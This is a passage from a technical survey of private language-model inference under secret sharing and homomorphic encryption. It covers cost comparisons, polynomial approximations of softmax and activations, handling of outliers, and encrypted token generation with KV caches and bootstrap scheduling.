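| Server 2's table | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each server's table looks random, and XORing the two tables gives the answers. If x is 2, the servers reveal the masked value 5, and each looks up position 5 in its own table. One finds 0 and the other finds 1, which are shares of the correct answer, 1. The servers communicate only to reveal the masked value.

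Such a table for 64-bit numbers would be impossibly long. Function secret sharing compresses each server's table into a short key whose length grows with the number of bits instead of the number of possible values. Like a triple, each key can be used for only one evaluation.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) builds a compiler on this idea. The compiler turns a function of one number, such as an activation, into at most two lookups on the masked value. One returns shares of all the comparison results, and the other returns shares of the polynomial coefficients for the interval containing the input. The parties then evaluate that polynomial by multiplying with Beaver triples. The random shift can split one interval in two, so the size of a key could reveal something about the mask. To prevent this, the compiler pads all keys for a given function to the same size. In a small test of one activation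 gate, padding raised the time from 0.264 to 1.014 milliseconds.

### Hybrids with homomorphic encryption

A client and a host without any helper can leave the matrix products to homomorphic encryption and use shares for everything else. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, do this with CKKS. The client keeps the decryption key, and the two parties switch from ciphertexts to shares as follows:

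1. The host has an encrypted result, say 7, and adds a random mask to it under encryption, say 40.
2. The client decrypts the sum and keeps 47 as its share.
3. The host keeps −40, or 61 modulo 101, as its share, and 47 + 61 leaves a remainder of 7.

To switch from shares back to ciphertexts, the client encrypts its share and the host adds its own share to the result. The parties also have to convert between the ciphertext modulus and the share modulus, which takes further interaction.

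Each return trip gives the host a fresh ciphertext, so the host never needs to do bootstrapping. Zhu and colleagues compared their hybrid with two encryption-only systems, THOR and Powerformer, using the same software library and the 12-layer model BERT-base. On a local network, the hybrid was 3.5 times as fast as THOR, which spent more than half its time on bootstrapping, and 1.9 times as fast as Powerformer. The advantage shrinks on slower networks. Unlike the encryption-only systems, the hybrid also requires the client to stay online and take part in every layer.

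Converting between CKKS ciphertexts and secret shares takes bandwidth. CKKS slots can hold complex numbers, but earlier hybrids sent only the real part. EncFormer puts a second vector in the imaginary part and drops moduli the ciphertext no longer needs. These changes cut the traffic for converting two vectors in both directions from 20.97 to 6.41 megabytes.

### Two parties, three parties or a dealer

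With three servers, a multiplication needs no triple. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses replicated sharing, which splits a number into three shares and gives each server two of them. For every product of a share of x and a share of w, at least one server then holds both factors. Each server adds up the products assigned to it, masks the sum with a random number, and sends the result to a neighbor. The three random numbers cancel out when the sums are added together. Any two servers can reconstruct the secret, so the method is secure only if no two collude.

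| Setting | Sent online for one 64-bit product, before truncation | Preparation | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client and host | One round, 32 bytes | The two make triples by oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption | No third party |
| Two servers and a dealer | One round, 32 bytes | The dealer supplies triples and keys | The servers do not collude, and the dealer colludes with neither |
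| Three servers, honest majority | One round, 24 bytes | Shared random seeds | No two servers collude |

The first row of the table describes multiplication with triples. A hybrid protocol avoids triples for the matrix products but sends ciphertexts instead. In the second row, the dealer can leave before the client's input arrives, but it knows the masks. If the dealer gives the masks to a server that has seen the masked values, that server can read everything.

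The setting determines which part of a transformer takes longest. Rathee and colleagues ran a model with 3 billion weights in all three settings. With two parties and no helper, multiplications took 92% of the time, although other operations caused 72.5% of the traffic. Comparisons, truncations and similar operations accounted for over 88% of both time and traffic with a dealer or a third server and a sequence of 2,048 tokens.

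The MARILL system changes the model to make computing on secret shares faster. The number of truncations and softmax evaluations in attention depends on the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that compute attention in parallel), not on their width. MARILL therefore merges similar heads into fewer, wider ones. On a programming benchmark, merging heads in groups of four made inference 2.25 times as fast and lowered the score from 61% to 57.9%. Deleting three quarters of the heads instead made inference slightly faster still, but lowered the score to 49.4%. MARILL can also leave the lower layers of an openly published model unchanged during fine-tuning. The client then runs those layers itself without cryptography, and only the private upper layers need the secret-sharing protocol.

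Most protocols for neural networks support at most four parties. For larger groups, *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses packed secret sharing. Adi Shamir's older scheme hides a secret as the value of a random polynomial at one point and gives each server the value at a different point. Packing hides k secrets at k points of the same polynomial, so one message serves k multiplications. But packing also lowers resistance to collusion. With eleven servers and a polynomial of degree 5, the scheme tolerates five colluding servers if each polynomial holds one secret, but only three if it holds three secrets. Compared with an unpacked protocol from 2024, packing reduced online traffic by up to 11.2 times and online running time by up to 2.6 times. Zhang and colleagues designed their protocol for image networks such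 as VGG16, so these gains may not carry over to transformers.

### Measurements on transformers

Iron, published in 2022, was the first of these systems to target transformers. It combined homomorphic encryption for the matrix products with special protocols for softmax, the GELU activation and normalization. Dong and colleagues criticize its general-purpose method for GELU as inefficient and note that it was tested only on number formats with few bits. Later systems have mostly tried to make these nonlinear steps more efficient and reduce the communication they require.

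BERT-base with an input of 128 tokens allows a rough comparison:

| System | Setting | Machines and network | Time | Online traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | Three servers | 32 processor threads each; 5 Gbit/s, 1 ms | 33.9 s | 10.8 GB |
| BOLT (2024) | Client and host, hybrid | 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms | 15.5 min | 63.6 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Client and host, hybrid | 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms | 4.3 min | 5.8 GB |
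| EncFormer (2026) | Client and host, hybrid | One A100 GPU; 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms | 2.1 min | 2.2 GB |
| SIGMA (2024) | Two servers and a dealer | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU each; 8 Gbit/s, 0.5 ms | 4.0 s | 1.1 GB per server |
| FuseFSS (2026) | Two servers and a dealer | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU each; 8 Gbit/s, 0.5 ms | 3.4 s | 0.9 GB per server |

The delays in the table are round-trip times. Zhu and colleagues took the BOLT and BumbleBee figures from those systems' own papers, so the hardware differs. For EncFormer they measured the computation and calculated the network delay. The traffic figures for all three hybrids omit the ciphertexts that the parties exchange when they convert to shares and back, which add about 10% to EncFormer's traffic. EncFormer is about 30,000 times slower than ordinary inference, which takes 4.5 milliseconds on the same GPU.

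Hardware can change the ranking. When Ma and colleagues ran BOLT and BumbleBee on their own processors, the two systems were nearly level. BOLT's two parties took 295 and 354 seconds, about a third of the published time, while BumbleBee took 290 seconds, slightly longer than its published time.

The table's times for SIGMA and FuseFSS omit the offline phase. For each BERT-base input, FuseFSS needs 1.1 seconds to generate keys, and the keys are 13.7 gigabytes, about 15 times the online traffic per server. SIGMA needs 1.3 seconds and 18.1 gigabytes. These online times are Ma and colleagues' projections for an ordinary fast network. They measured 1.6 seconds for SIGMA and 1.15 for FuseFSS in a setup where communication took only a fraction of a second.

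SHAFT (2025) computes softmax on secret shares in a constant number of rounds, regardless of input length. Ma and colleagues tried to include it with GPT-2, but SHAFT's GPU code was incompatible with their hardware.

PUMA was the first system to run LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, under multiparty computation. Given a prompt of eight tokens, it took 200 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes of traffic to produce one token, and 365 seconds to produce two. It ran on three cloud servers, each with 128 threads and a terabyte of memory, with a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds between them. FuseFSS processed 16 tokens with the same model in 5.6 seconds, and 64 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B in 10.6 seconds, compared with 12.5 seconds for SIGMA. FuseFSS and SIGMA both used GPUs and a dealer. FuseFSS also treats the weights as public by default, whereas PUMA splits them among the servers.

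The keys are again a larger burden than the online computation. For 64 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B, FuseFSS uses 160 gigabytes of preparation material, which takes 6.6 seconds to generate. Sending it over a single 8-gigabit-per-second link would take 160 seconds, about 15 times as long as the online computation. The servers could receive the keys overnight, but a service would have to store a fresh set for every request it expected during the day.

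Longer inputs increase time and traffic disproportionately because attention compares every token with every other. When Ma and colleagues lengthened BERT-base's input from 128 to 512 tokens, online traffic grew from 0.9 to 6.3 gigabytes. Rathee and colleagues cited 23 seconds and 15.9 gigabytes for SIGMA to produce the first token from a 1,024-token prompt with a 137-million-weight model. They estimated that a 7-billion-weight model would need about 6.5 minutes and 240 gigabytes.

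### How network delay limits the speed

Even with infinitely fast processors and unlimited bandwidth, the servers would have to wait for each other's messages. A model cannot start on the next token until it has chosen the last one, so for a single conversation

tokens per second ≤ 1 / (layers × rounds per layer × round-trip time).

Ma and colleagues project total time by adding computing time, transmission time and the delay of all rounds, so the number of rounds, R, can be calculated. For BERT-base with FuseFSS, the total is 1.02 + 1.78 + 0.0005R = 3.36 seconds, which makes R about 1,115, or 93 for each of the 12 layers. Zhu and colleagues count only seven rounds per layer for EncFormer, 18 for BOLT and 30 for BLB, another hybrid from 2025. But they treat a whole comparison as one round and leave out the conversions, so seven is best read as a lower limit. EncFormer's count is also low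 partly because it replaces softmax with a fifth power divided by a constant.

If a model with 32 layers, such as Llama-3-8B, needed the same number of rounds per layer, network delay alone would impose these limits:

| Round-trip time | 93 rounds per layer | 7 rounds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms, same data center | 3.4 tokens per second | 45 tokens per second |
| 0.5 ms, local network | 0.67 tokens per second | 8.9 tokens per second |
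| 4 ms, regional network | One token every 12 seconds | 1.1 tokens per second |
| 80 ms, between continents | One token every 4 minutes | One token every 18 seconds |

Serving many conversations at once raises the total output but does not speed up any one of them. Two servers in one building can exchange messages quickly, but a single operator or intruder may gain access to both, which would break the trust assumption. Separate companies in different countries are less likely to pool their shares, but distance slows their messages. Light in optical fiber takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers and back. At 93 rounds per layer, that adds up to 30 seconds per token.

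### Servers that cheat

All the times above assume semi-honest parties. A malicious server could add 3 to its share before the servers reveal a number, and the other server would accept the wrong total. The standard defense attaches a tag to every shared value. The servers hold shares of a secret key, say 10, and for each value x they also hold shares of 10x, so the value 7 has the tag 70. If a cheater changes the 7 to a 10, it must also raise the tag by 30, but it does not know the key. Modulo 101, it would guess correctly once in 101 attempts, and real systems use numbers large enough to make the chance of success negligible.

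The tags roughly double the data for each share, and the triples need tags too. Before releasing the result, the servers must check the values they revealed, but they can combine many checks into one. Function secret sharing needs extra protection because a cheating server can also return a false lookup result. SHARK (Gupta and colleagues, 2025) protects this kind of inference against malicious servers. SIGMA and FuseFSS do not, and Ma and colleagues list stronger adversaries as future work. Checks between the two servers also don't protect against a dishonest dealer, who could give the masks to one of them.

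## Softmax, activation functions and normalization under encryption

A CKKS host can only add and multiply, so it must approximate the exponentials, divisions and square roots in a transformer, either with a single polynomial or by repeating a short polynomial formula. A numerically stable softmax also needs a maximum, which is not a polynomial either.

TFHE's table lookups avoid the problem but handle one value at a time. *Softmax in Concrete Numpy*, a forum reply from the encryption software company Zama, describes a softmax over k scores that takes k lookups for the exponentials, one for the reciprocal and 2k for the products, or 385 lookups for 128 scores. The reply recommends computing softmax without encryption instead. A client can do this for a classifier's final scores after decrypting them, but for the softmax inside every attention layer it would have to stay online throughout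 inference.

### Polynomials and the intervals they cover

A polynomial approximates another function well only over a limited interval. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates the exponential fairly well near zero. At x = −0.5 it gives 0.625, where the correct value is 0.607, but at x = −4 it gives 5 instead of 0.018.

Designers usually choose the minimax polynomial, which has the smallest possible worst-case error on a given interval for its degree. A higher degree reduces the error but takes more computation. According to Cho, Hanrot and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Accurate Homomorphic Softmax Evaluation*, a polynomial of degree d uses log₂(d + 1) levels, rounded up, and a number of ciphertext multiplications proportional to √d. Fan and colleagues give a degree that is always sufficient:

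d ≥ h (C/τ)^(1/s).

Here h is half the length of the interval, τ is the allowed error, s measures how smooth the function is, and C is a constant that depends on the function. Doubling the interval doubles the degree. Halving the error also doubles it if s = 1, but raises it by only 19% if s = 4. The activation function ReLU, which returns the larger of x and 0, has s = 1 because of its sharp corner at zero. Very smooth functions, such as the exponential, need far lower degrees than the formula suggests.

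An input outside the interval on which a polynomial approximation was fitted can ruin the result. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (Woo, Ryu and Kim, 2026) fits a degree-14 polynomial to ReLU between −1 and 1. At x = 1.5, just outside that interval, the polynomial's error is about 4,090.

The host cannot notice such an error because it never sees the values. Designers usually run the model on sample texts or images, record the largest values at each step, and add a margin. Fan and colleagues use a margin of 20%. They found similar ranges on two collections of general English text, although some layers differed. They note that this does not guarantee every future input will stay within the range.

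Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, searched for inputs that push activations outside the intervals their polynomial approximations cover. By making small changes to ordinary images, they corrupted the output for about 47% of the inputs they tried on one image classifier. A single activation outside its interval can corrupt the result, because its huge output pushes later activations out of range too. To prevent this, they calculate provable bounds for every neuron and build the polynomials to cover them. This works for fully connected and convolutional layers, but they do not list attention among the layers it covers.

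A protection that takes less computation is to squeeze large inputs into the interval first. The cubic x − 4x³/27 maps 0.5 to 0.48, 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 0.81, so it keeps small values almost unchanged and brings everything between −2 and 2 into the interval from −1 to 1. Repeating the step with suitable scaling covers a range that grows exponentially with the number of repetitions. The output for a large input is then bounded but may still be wrong. Clipping causes little error for tanh, which is nearly flat for large inputs, but more for ReLU, which keeps rising. Woo and colleagues therefore choose the interval that minimizes the average squared error over the expected inputs, counting both the approximation error inside the interval and the clipping error outside it.

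The way a language model's activation function is approximated affects both the range of inputs it can handle and the computation it needs. The earlier encrypted system NEXUS split GELU into pieces and used polynomial comparisons to find the piece that contained the input. *MOAI* (2026) reports that NEXUS's range, from −8 to 8, was too small for BERT-base, and uses a single polynomial of degree 23 between −20 and 10. *Powerformer* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2025) instead nests several small polynomials. Nesting multiplies their degrees but only adds their levels, so polynomials of degree 5, 5, 5 and 7 give a total degree of 875 in 12 levels. For the same accuracy, this took about 4.7 times less computation than NEXUS's method.

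### Newton's iteration

Normalization divides a vector by a square root. Newton's method finds 1/√a by repeating

y ← y(3 − ay²)/2,

which contains only additions and multiplications once the host treats the division by 2 as a multiplication by 0.5. For a = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, the steps are:

1. 0.4 × (3 − 4 × 0.16)/2 = 0.472
2. 0.472 × (3 − 4 × 0.2228)/2 = 0.498
3. a third step gives 0.49998, and the correct value is 0.5.

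Once the guess is close, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. But a bad first guess can lead to the wrong answer. Starting from 0.9, the first step gives −0.108, and the iteration then settles on −0.5 instead of 0.5. The host cannot see a, so it needs one first guess that works for every possible a. If a can be very small, a safe guess may be far below the answer, and each step increases it by at most 50%.

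Park, Park and colleagues (2026) compare Newton's method with a direct polynomial approximation in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*. Newton's method needs less computation but uses more levels, especially on a wide interval, so it may require more bootstrapping. For the inverse square roots inside softmax, they chose polynomials of degree 128, which use eight levels.

### Softmax by halving and squaring

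Ordinary software subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, so that no exponential exceeds 1. This doesn't change the result, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Under homomorphic encryption, finding the maximum takes a long series of comparisons, each computed with a deep polynomial. The exponentials also range so widely that the division is hard to approximate.

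Cho and colleagues avoid both difficulties by computing softmax for smaller scores, then squaring and rescaling the result. If the scores are 2 and 0, halving them gives 1 and 0, whose softmax is 0.731 and 0.269. Squaring these shares gives 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing each by their sum, 0.607, gives 0.881 and 0.119, the softmax of the original scores. This works because squaring an exponential doubles its exponent, which reverses the halving.

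For larger scores, the host divides them by 2ᵏ at the start and repeats the squaring k times. Before squaring in each round, it divides the numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that their squares add up to one. The inverse square root is by far the deepest part of a round, but the host needs only one per row of scores, so it can pack these few values into separate ciphertexts and bootstrap only those. Cho and colleagues measured speeds 2.5 to 8 times those of HETAL, an earlier method that computes the maximum.

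The method still requires scores to lie between a known bound −M and 0. Subtracting the same constant from every score leaves softmax unchanged, so the host can subtract a public estimate of the maximum, taken from sample texts. Lim and colleagues do this in Tricycle, described above, as do Fan and colleagues. If the estimate is too low, scores can fall outside the interval, while an estimate that is too high requires a wider interval and sometimes more rounds. Fan and colleagues needed two rounds in most layers of Llama-3-8B, but four in the first two layers and five in the last.

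*ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) combines an estimated maximum with delayed normalization that avoids divisions. These changes reduced bootstrapping by up to 46%. The whole system, which also has a new matrix method, ran 1.4 times as fast as earlier systems on BERT-Tiny, a very small model, and lost 0 to 1.5% accuracy on three tasks.

### Why outliers are costly

All slots in a ciphertext normally go through the same polynomial, so if one value is large, the host must use a wide interval, and hence a high-degree polynomial, for thousands of small ones too. Language models regularly produce such outliers. Some come from attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of the attention whatever the text is about. In Llama-2-7B, the values can exceed 1,000 when certain special tokens first appear.

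Park and colleagues place these tokens in front of every prompt. The prefix is the same for all users and reveals nothing, so the host can compute its keys and values once, without encryption, and store them in the KV cache. The encrypted tokens that follow then have much smaller values:

| Input to | Largest value without prefix | Largest value with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 39.24 | 32.78 |
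| SiLU | 23.00 | 10.82 |
| Normalization | 2,243.97 | 7.65 |

Other outliers occur because certain positions in the model's vectors hold large values for almost every token. An orthogonal rotation spreads such a value over many positions without changing the vector's length. For example, one rotation in four dimensions turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest entry. If R is the rotation and W the next weight matrix, the host can replace W with WRᵀ, because (WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx. The host does this once, on unencrypted weights, so the rotation needs no encrypted operations. For the output of the last feed-forward matrix, the prefix alone reduced the largest value from 310.56 to 12.14, rotation alone reduced it to 14.86, and both together reduced it to 1.92.

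Smaller values also help bootstrapping, which is accurate only on slots between −1 and 1. Park and colleagues divide each slot by its expected bound before bootstrapping and multiply by the same bound afterwards. A value at twice its bound loses only two more bits of precision, so they can use the observed bounds without a margin. They need more cautious bounds for polynomials, where an outlier grows instead of only losing precision.

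### How much error a model tolerates

Park and colleagues simulated the encrypted steps in ordinary arithmetic with added noise to find out how precise those steps must be. With errors of about 2⁻¹², or 12 bits of precision, perplexity matched that of normal 16-bit inference, at 5.49 for Llama-2-7B and 6.13 for Llama-3-8B. With 9 bits, it rose to 5.51 and 6.33.

Fan and colleagues tested whether every function needs 12 bits of precision. They added random errors to Llama-3-8B and increased them one function at a time, as long as perplexity rose by no more than 0.001. The errors in SiLU could reach about 0.02, 82 times the 12-bit limit. With these looser limits, the degrees of the SiLU polynomials across all 32 layers summed to 736 instead of 2,048. The time for a complete feed-forward part fell only from 4.30 to 3.98 seconds, because matrix products take up most of it.

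Random noise was a poor predictor of the damage from real polynomials, whose errors are systematic. When Fan and colleagues ran the actual polynomials without encryption, perplexity rose from 12.67 to 12.79, about 120 times the increase they had allowed in the noise test. The rise was nearly the same with uniform 12-bit precision, so the looser budgets did not cause it. The test covered only eight short text samples. Fan and colleagues give no perplexity for the fully encrypted model, but in a separate test, three encrypted runs on one prompt all produced the expected next token.

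### The same functions on secret shares

Servers that hold secret shares can compare numbers exactly, so they don't need an estimated maximum or a single polynomial for the whole range. They still approximate the exponential, but they can use a separate low-degree polynomial for each part of the range.

*Nimbus* (2024), a two-party system, approximates GELU and softmax with low-degree polynomials that are most accurate for common inputs. This made computing these functions 2.9 to 4.0 times as fast as with the best earlier polynomial approximations, with an average accuracy loss of 0.08% compared with unprotected inference.

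Replacing softmax altogether may gain little in this setting. *On MPC-friendly Softmax* (Keller and Sun, 2026) tests a substitute from 2017 that uses ReLU instead of the exponential. The substitute always lowered accuracy and gave a significant speedup only for a network with one layer. Keller and Sun recommend the original softmax and present an exponentiation protocol that needs up to four times less communication. Their tests cover softmax at a network's output and in training, so they are only indirect evidence about softmax in attention.

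### Models redesigned for encryption

MPCFormer, published in 2023, replaced each exponential in softmax with a square:

(xⱼ + c)² / Σₖ (xₖ + c)².

With c = 5, the scores 2 and 0 give shares of 0.662 and 0.338 instead of softmax's 0.881 and 0.119. A trained model would not work well with such different attention, so MPCFormer used distillation, training the altered model to imitate the original. Park, Lee and Lee report that accuracy still fell, and that the remaining division is a bottleneck under homomorphic encryption.

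Powerformer also removes the division. It computes (x + 5)⁵ and divides by a constant fixed after training, which is the same as multiplying by a known number. EncFormer uses the same form. Powerformer likewise replaces the divisor in normalization with a constant. Its softmax substitute needs three levels, compared with 30 for softmax in THOR, the fastest encryption-only system at the time.

On BERT-base with 128 tokens, Powerformer took 344.5 seconds and THOR took 626. Bootstrapping accounted for 234 of the 282 seconds saved. Powerformer averaged 83.1% accuracy on three classification tasks, compared with 82.9% for the original model. On a different task with 256 tokens, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 75.6%.

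Ordinary normalization shrinks a vector that has grown too large, but a fixed constant does not adapt to the vector's size. During training, some values grew so large that they dominated the calculation, a problem Park, Lee and Lee call feature explosion. Enlarging the constant by a factor of 1.2 prevented this for 128 tokens, but 256 tokens required a factor of 1.9.

Gaussian-kernel attention replaces the usual score with the exponential of the negative squared distance between a query and a key, which can never exceed 1. The host therefore doesn't need to find the maximum score, and it skips the division because the weights no longer have to add up to one. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) combines this with a lighter form of fine-tuning in a BERT-style model and reports significant speedups in both training and inference. Park, Lee and Lee count it among the designs that lose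 accuracy. *Felid* (2026) instead proposes the Epanechnikov kernel, a simple curve that falls to zero at a fixed distance.

A more radical change is to drop attention. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, use Mamba-2, a state-space model that reads a text while updating a memory of fixed size. In simplified form, each token k changes the memory h by

hₖ = aₖhₖ₋₁ + sₖ,

where aₖ and sₖ depend on the token. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. But 2,048 updates in a row would need far too many levels, so FESC combines updates in pairs. Multiplying the memory by 0.5 and adding 2, then multiplying by 0.5 and adding 3, is the same as multiplying by 0.25 and adding 4. Since neighboring pairs can in turn be combined, the number of successive steps grows only with the logarithm of the length.

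FESC combines CKKS with secret sharing between client and host, which handles exponentials, activations and normalization. With a 12-layer model, it processed 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100 GPU, faster than the published result for AEGIS, an encryption-only system that runs BERT-base with full attention on four GPUs. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy on long documents is close to that of the unencrypted model. The client has to stay online, and the model owner needs a state-space model instead of an existing transformer.

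### Preserving a model or retraining it

*Efficient Softmax Reformulation for Homomorphic Encryption via Moment Generating Function* (2026) distinguishes softmax approximation, which keeps the original function but requires a lot of computation, from softmax replacement, which uses a simpler function. The same choice arises for normalization and activation functions. In *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) call a system model-preserving if it runs a standard language model without retraining or architectural substitutions and keeps the entire prompt encrypted. Only 20% of the implementations they surveyed qualify. Park and colleagues' system does not, because it encrypts only the last 128 of up to 4,096 tokens, although it keeps Llama's original functions.

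Some designs retrain the model because approximations accurate enough for an unmodified model use high degrees and many levels. The objections to retraining are partly practical. The owner needs the data and computing power to retrain, and must retrain and test the model for every release. A hospital that has approved a model for medical summaries would have to approve the retrained one as well. *PowerSoftmax*, which also proposes a redesign, warns that replacing components before training may not scale to large models.

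Al Badawi and colleagues found that approximations that preserve the original model maintain high accuracy from BERT-Tiny to Llama-3-8B. Redesigning the model has also not kept a clear speed advantage. Tricycle, which keeps softmax, takes 100.5 seconds for BERT-base with 128 tokens, and its developers report that it is 3.4 times as fast as Powerformer. That figure equals the ratio of the two published times, so different hardware may explain part of the difference.

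Most accuracy results for redesigned transformers come from classification with small models. The 2024 version of PowerSoftmax, *Power-Softmax*, reports models of about 1.4 billion weights that replace the exponential with a power and perform comparably to the originals on reasoning tasks. But it does not fully evaluate their text generation, where each token depends on the ones before it and small errors can accumulate.

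## Generating text from an encrypted prompt

Most of the encrypted models described so far run only once over a prompt. To write an answer, the host has to run the model again for every new token, and each new run depends on the token chosen in the previous one, which the host must not see. The first systems to do all of this under homomorphic encryption appeared in the autumn of 2026.

### One request, step by step

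Suppose the hospital sends 128 tokens of a patient's record to Themis, the encrypted version of Llama-3-8B that Fan and colleagues built. The request goes through four stages:

1. The hospital's computer cuts the text into tokens, looks up the vector for each one and encrypts the vectors. It sends them to the host with the evaluation keys.
2. The host multiplies the encrypted vectors by its readable weights to get queries, keys and values. It then computes attention and the feed-forward part, with polynomials in place of softmax, SiLU and normalization.
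3. Before the next layer, the host bootstraps the ciphertexts to restore their levels. Layers with a deeper softmax also need bootstraps partway through.
4. After 32 layers, the host returns an encrypted result, which the hospital decrypts.

A typical middle layer took 11.12 seconds on one H100 GPU. The feed-forward part took 4.32 seconds of this, bootstrapping 2.30, attention 1.40, and rearranging numbers between slots 1.27. All 32 layers took 366.4 seconds, not counting the hospital's own work in the first stage. The same test took 1,651.9 seconds with a data layout adapted from the earlier system THOR. Much of the saving comes from encoding each weight once and reusing it for several ciphertexts, which cut the encoding time in one layer from 30.33 seconds to 1.07 seconds.

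### Why one pass is not an answer

The pass produces a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary. These scores determine only the next token, so a 100-token summary takes 100 passes, one after another. If the host repeated the full computation for each pass, the summary would take more than ten hours at Themis's speed.

The simplest way to continue is to have the client pick each token. The host returns the encrypted scores, and the hospital decrypts them, picks a token, encrypts its vector and sends it back. The hospital can use any rule for picking tokens and can stop when the model produces its end-of-text token, but it has to stay online until the answer is complete. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) calculated that with GPT-2 small, the client would be online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens, and the host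 would save only 2.2% of its computing time per token. For Llama-3-8B, they project 6.9 hours and a saving of 1.5%.

Returning to the host also weakens the security argument. A number decrypted from CKKS contains a small error, and an attacker who learns decrypted values can use these errors to recover the secret key. Kanpak and Unat's proof therefore assumes that nothing the host sees the client do, including a retry, depends on a decrypted value.

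CipherGenome has the client compute the nonlinear steps as well. The client decrypts the intermediate values, computes exponentials and square roots exactly, and returns freshly encrypted results with their levels restored, so the host needs no polynomial approximations. But the client must take part in every layer, not just after every token, and it sees the model's intermediate values. Someone who knows enough inputs and outputs of a matrix product can solve for the matrix, so this arrangement suits a public model better than a secret one.

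### An encrypted KV cache

The host can avoid most of the repeated work with a KV cache, as ordinary systems do, regardless of who picks the tokens. This is awkward under encryption because the data changes shape between prompt processing and decoding. A long prompt fills the slots of many ciphertexts, but during decoding the host processes one token at a time, and a vector of 4,096 numbers fills only an eighth of a ciphertext with 32,768 slots. Any operation on that ciphertext takes as long as if it were full.

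Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, fill the empty slots with interleaved copies of the vector. The earlier example, with the matrix of numbers from 1 to 16 and the vector (1, 2, 3, 4), shows how this helps in a ciphertext with eight slots:

1. The host starts from (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4) and rotates it by one slot to get (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 1). Every other slot now holds the original vector, and the slots between them hold the vector shifted by one.
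2. It multiplies this by the first two diagonals of the matrix, also interleaved, (1, 2, 6, 7, 11, 12, 16, 13). The products are (1, 4, 12, 21, 33, 48, 64, 13).
3. It rotates the vector from step 1 by four slots to get (3, 4, 4, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3), and multiplies by the other two diagonals, (3, 4, 8, 5, 9, 10, 14, 15). The products are (9, 16, 32, 5, 9, 20, 28, 45).
4. It adds the two sets of products, then adds a copy of the sum rotated by one slot. The result is (30, 64, 70, 68, 110, 160, 150, 68).

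The correct answer, (30, 70, 110, 150), is in every other slot, and the host can clear the remaining slots as part of a multiplication in the next layer. This takes three rotations and one level. Padding the vector with zeros instead takes six rotations and two levels.

Cachemir interleaves the keys of several tokens in one ciphertext and spreads each value vector over several ciphertexts. Attention then produces its output in the layout that the next matrix product needs, and adding a token to the cache takes almost no computation. On CPUs, Yu and colleagues measured a 67-fold speedup over THOR, which has no cache. With a GPU, Cachemir produces a Llama-3-8B token in less than 100 seconds.

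Decoding also gives the host more choice about where to bootstrap. During prefill, the numbers inside a softmax or an activation function occupy many ciphertexts, so earlier systems bootstrapped only between operations. During decoding, those numbers fit into one ciphertext, and bootstrapping in the middle of a function may be better. Searching all the possible positions in a full model would take too long, so Cachemir searches a single layer and repeats the best arrangement in the others. This nearly halves bootstrapping time for Llama-3-8B.

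Cachemir's host does not choose the tokens, however. As Kanpak and Unat point out, they come from outside the encrypted computation.

### Choosing a token without seeing it

If the host chooses the token itself, it must find the highest score without learning which one it is. The CutMax method does this without comparisons, by repeatedly sharpening the differences between the scores. Squaring is a simplified example. If three tokens have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, squaring them and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Two more rounds give 0.983, 0.017 and 0.001. The result approaches a one-hot vector, with a one for the chosen token and zeros for all others.

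The host then uses this encrypted vector to look up the chosen token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. If the three embeddings are (2, 1), (5, 3) and (4, 0), a perfect one-hot vector returns 1·(2, 1) + 0·(5, 3) + 0·(4, 0) = (2, 1). The slightly blurred vector above returns about (2.05, 1.03). The host has to include every token in the vocabulary in this sum because it can't see which one was chosen.

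NEXUS, one of the first systems to run a transformer without the client's help, already produced an encrypted one-hot vector as its final output. But it returned the vector to the client instead of feeding the token it encoded back into the model.

Always taking the highest score makes the output deterministic, whereas chatbots usually draw the next token at random according to its probability. One way to do this is to add up the probabilities in order and pick the first token whose running total exceeds a random number between 0 and 1. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, so a random number of 0.6 selects the second token. Hyperion, a 2026 system by Lim, Liu and colleagues, applies this method to encrypted scores for a full vocabulary. It covers only the sampling step, but Kanpak and Unat quote its developers' plan to build it into a complete model later.

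### The whole loop on the host

Kanpak and Unat's system, AR-HE, connects these parts. The client sends one encrypted prompt and can then go offline. For each token, the host runs the model, selects the token, looks up its embedding and writes the embedding into the next free place in the encrypted text. The client later collects the encrypted one-hot vectors and decrypts them.

The level of every ciphertext depends only on the model, the layout and the length of the text, so the host can schedule all the bootstraps in advance without decrypting anything, and the schedule reveals nothing about the words. Before each stage, the host checks whether a ciphertext has enough levels left and bootstraps it if not. The client has to fix the number of tokens at the start because the host cannot tell when the model has finished. The host generates that many tokens, and the client discards any that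 follow the end-of-text token.

Bootstrapping dominates the running time, at 0.37 seconds each on an H100. Kanpak and Unat reduced the number for one token of GPT-2 small in three steps:

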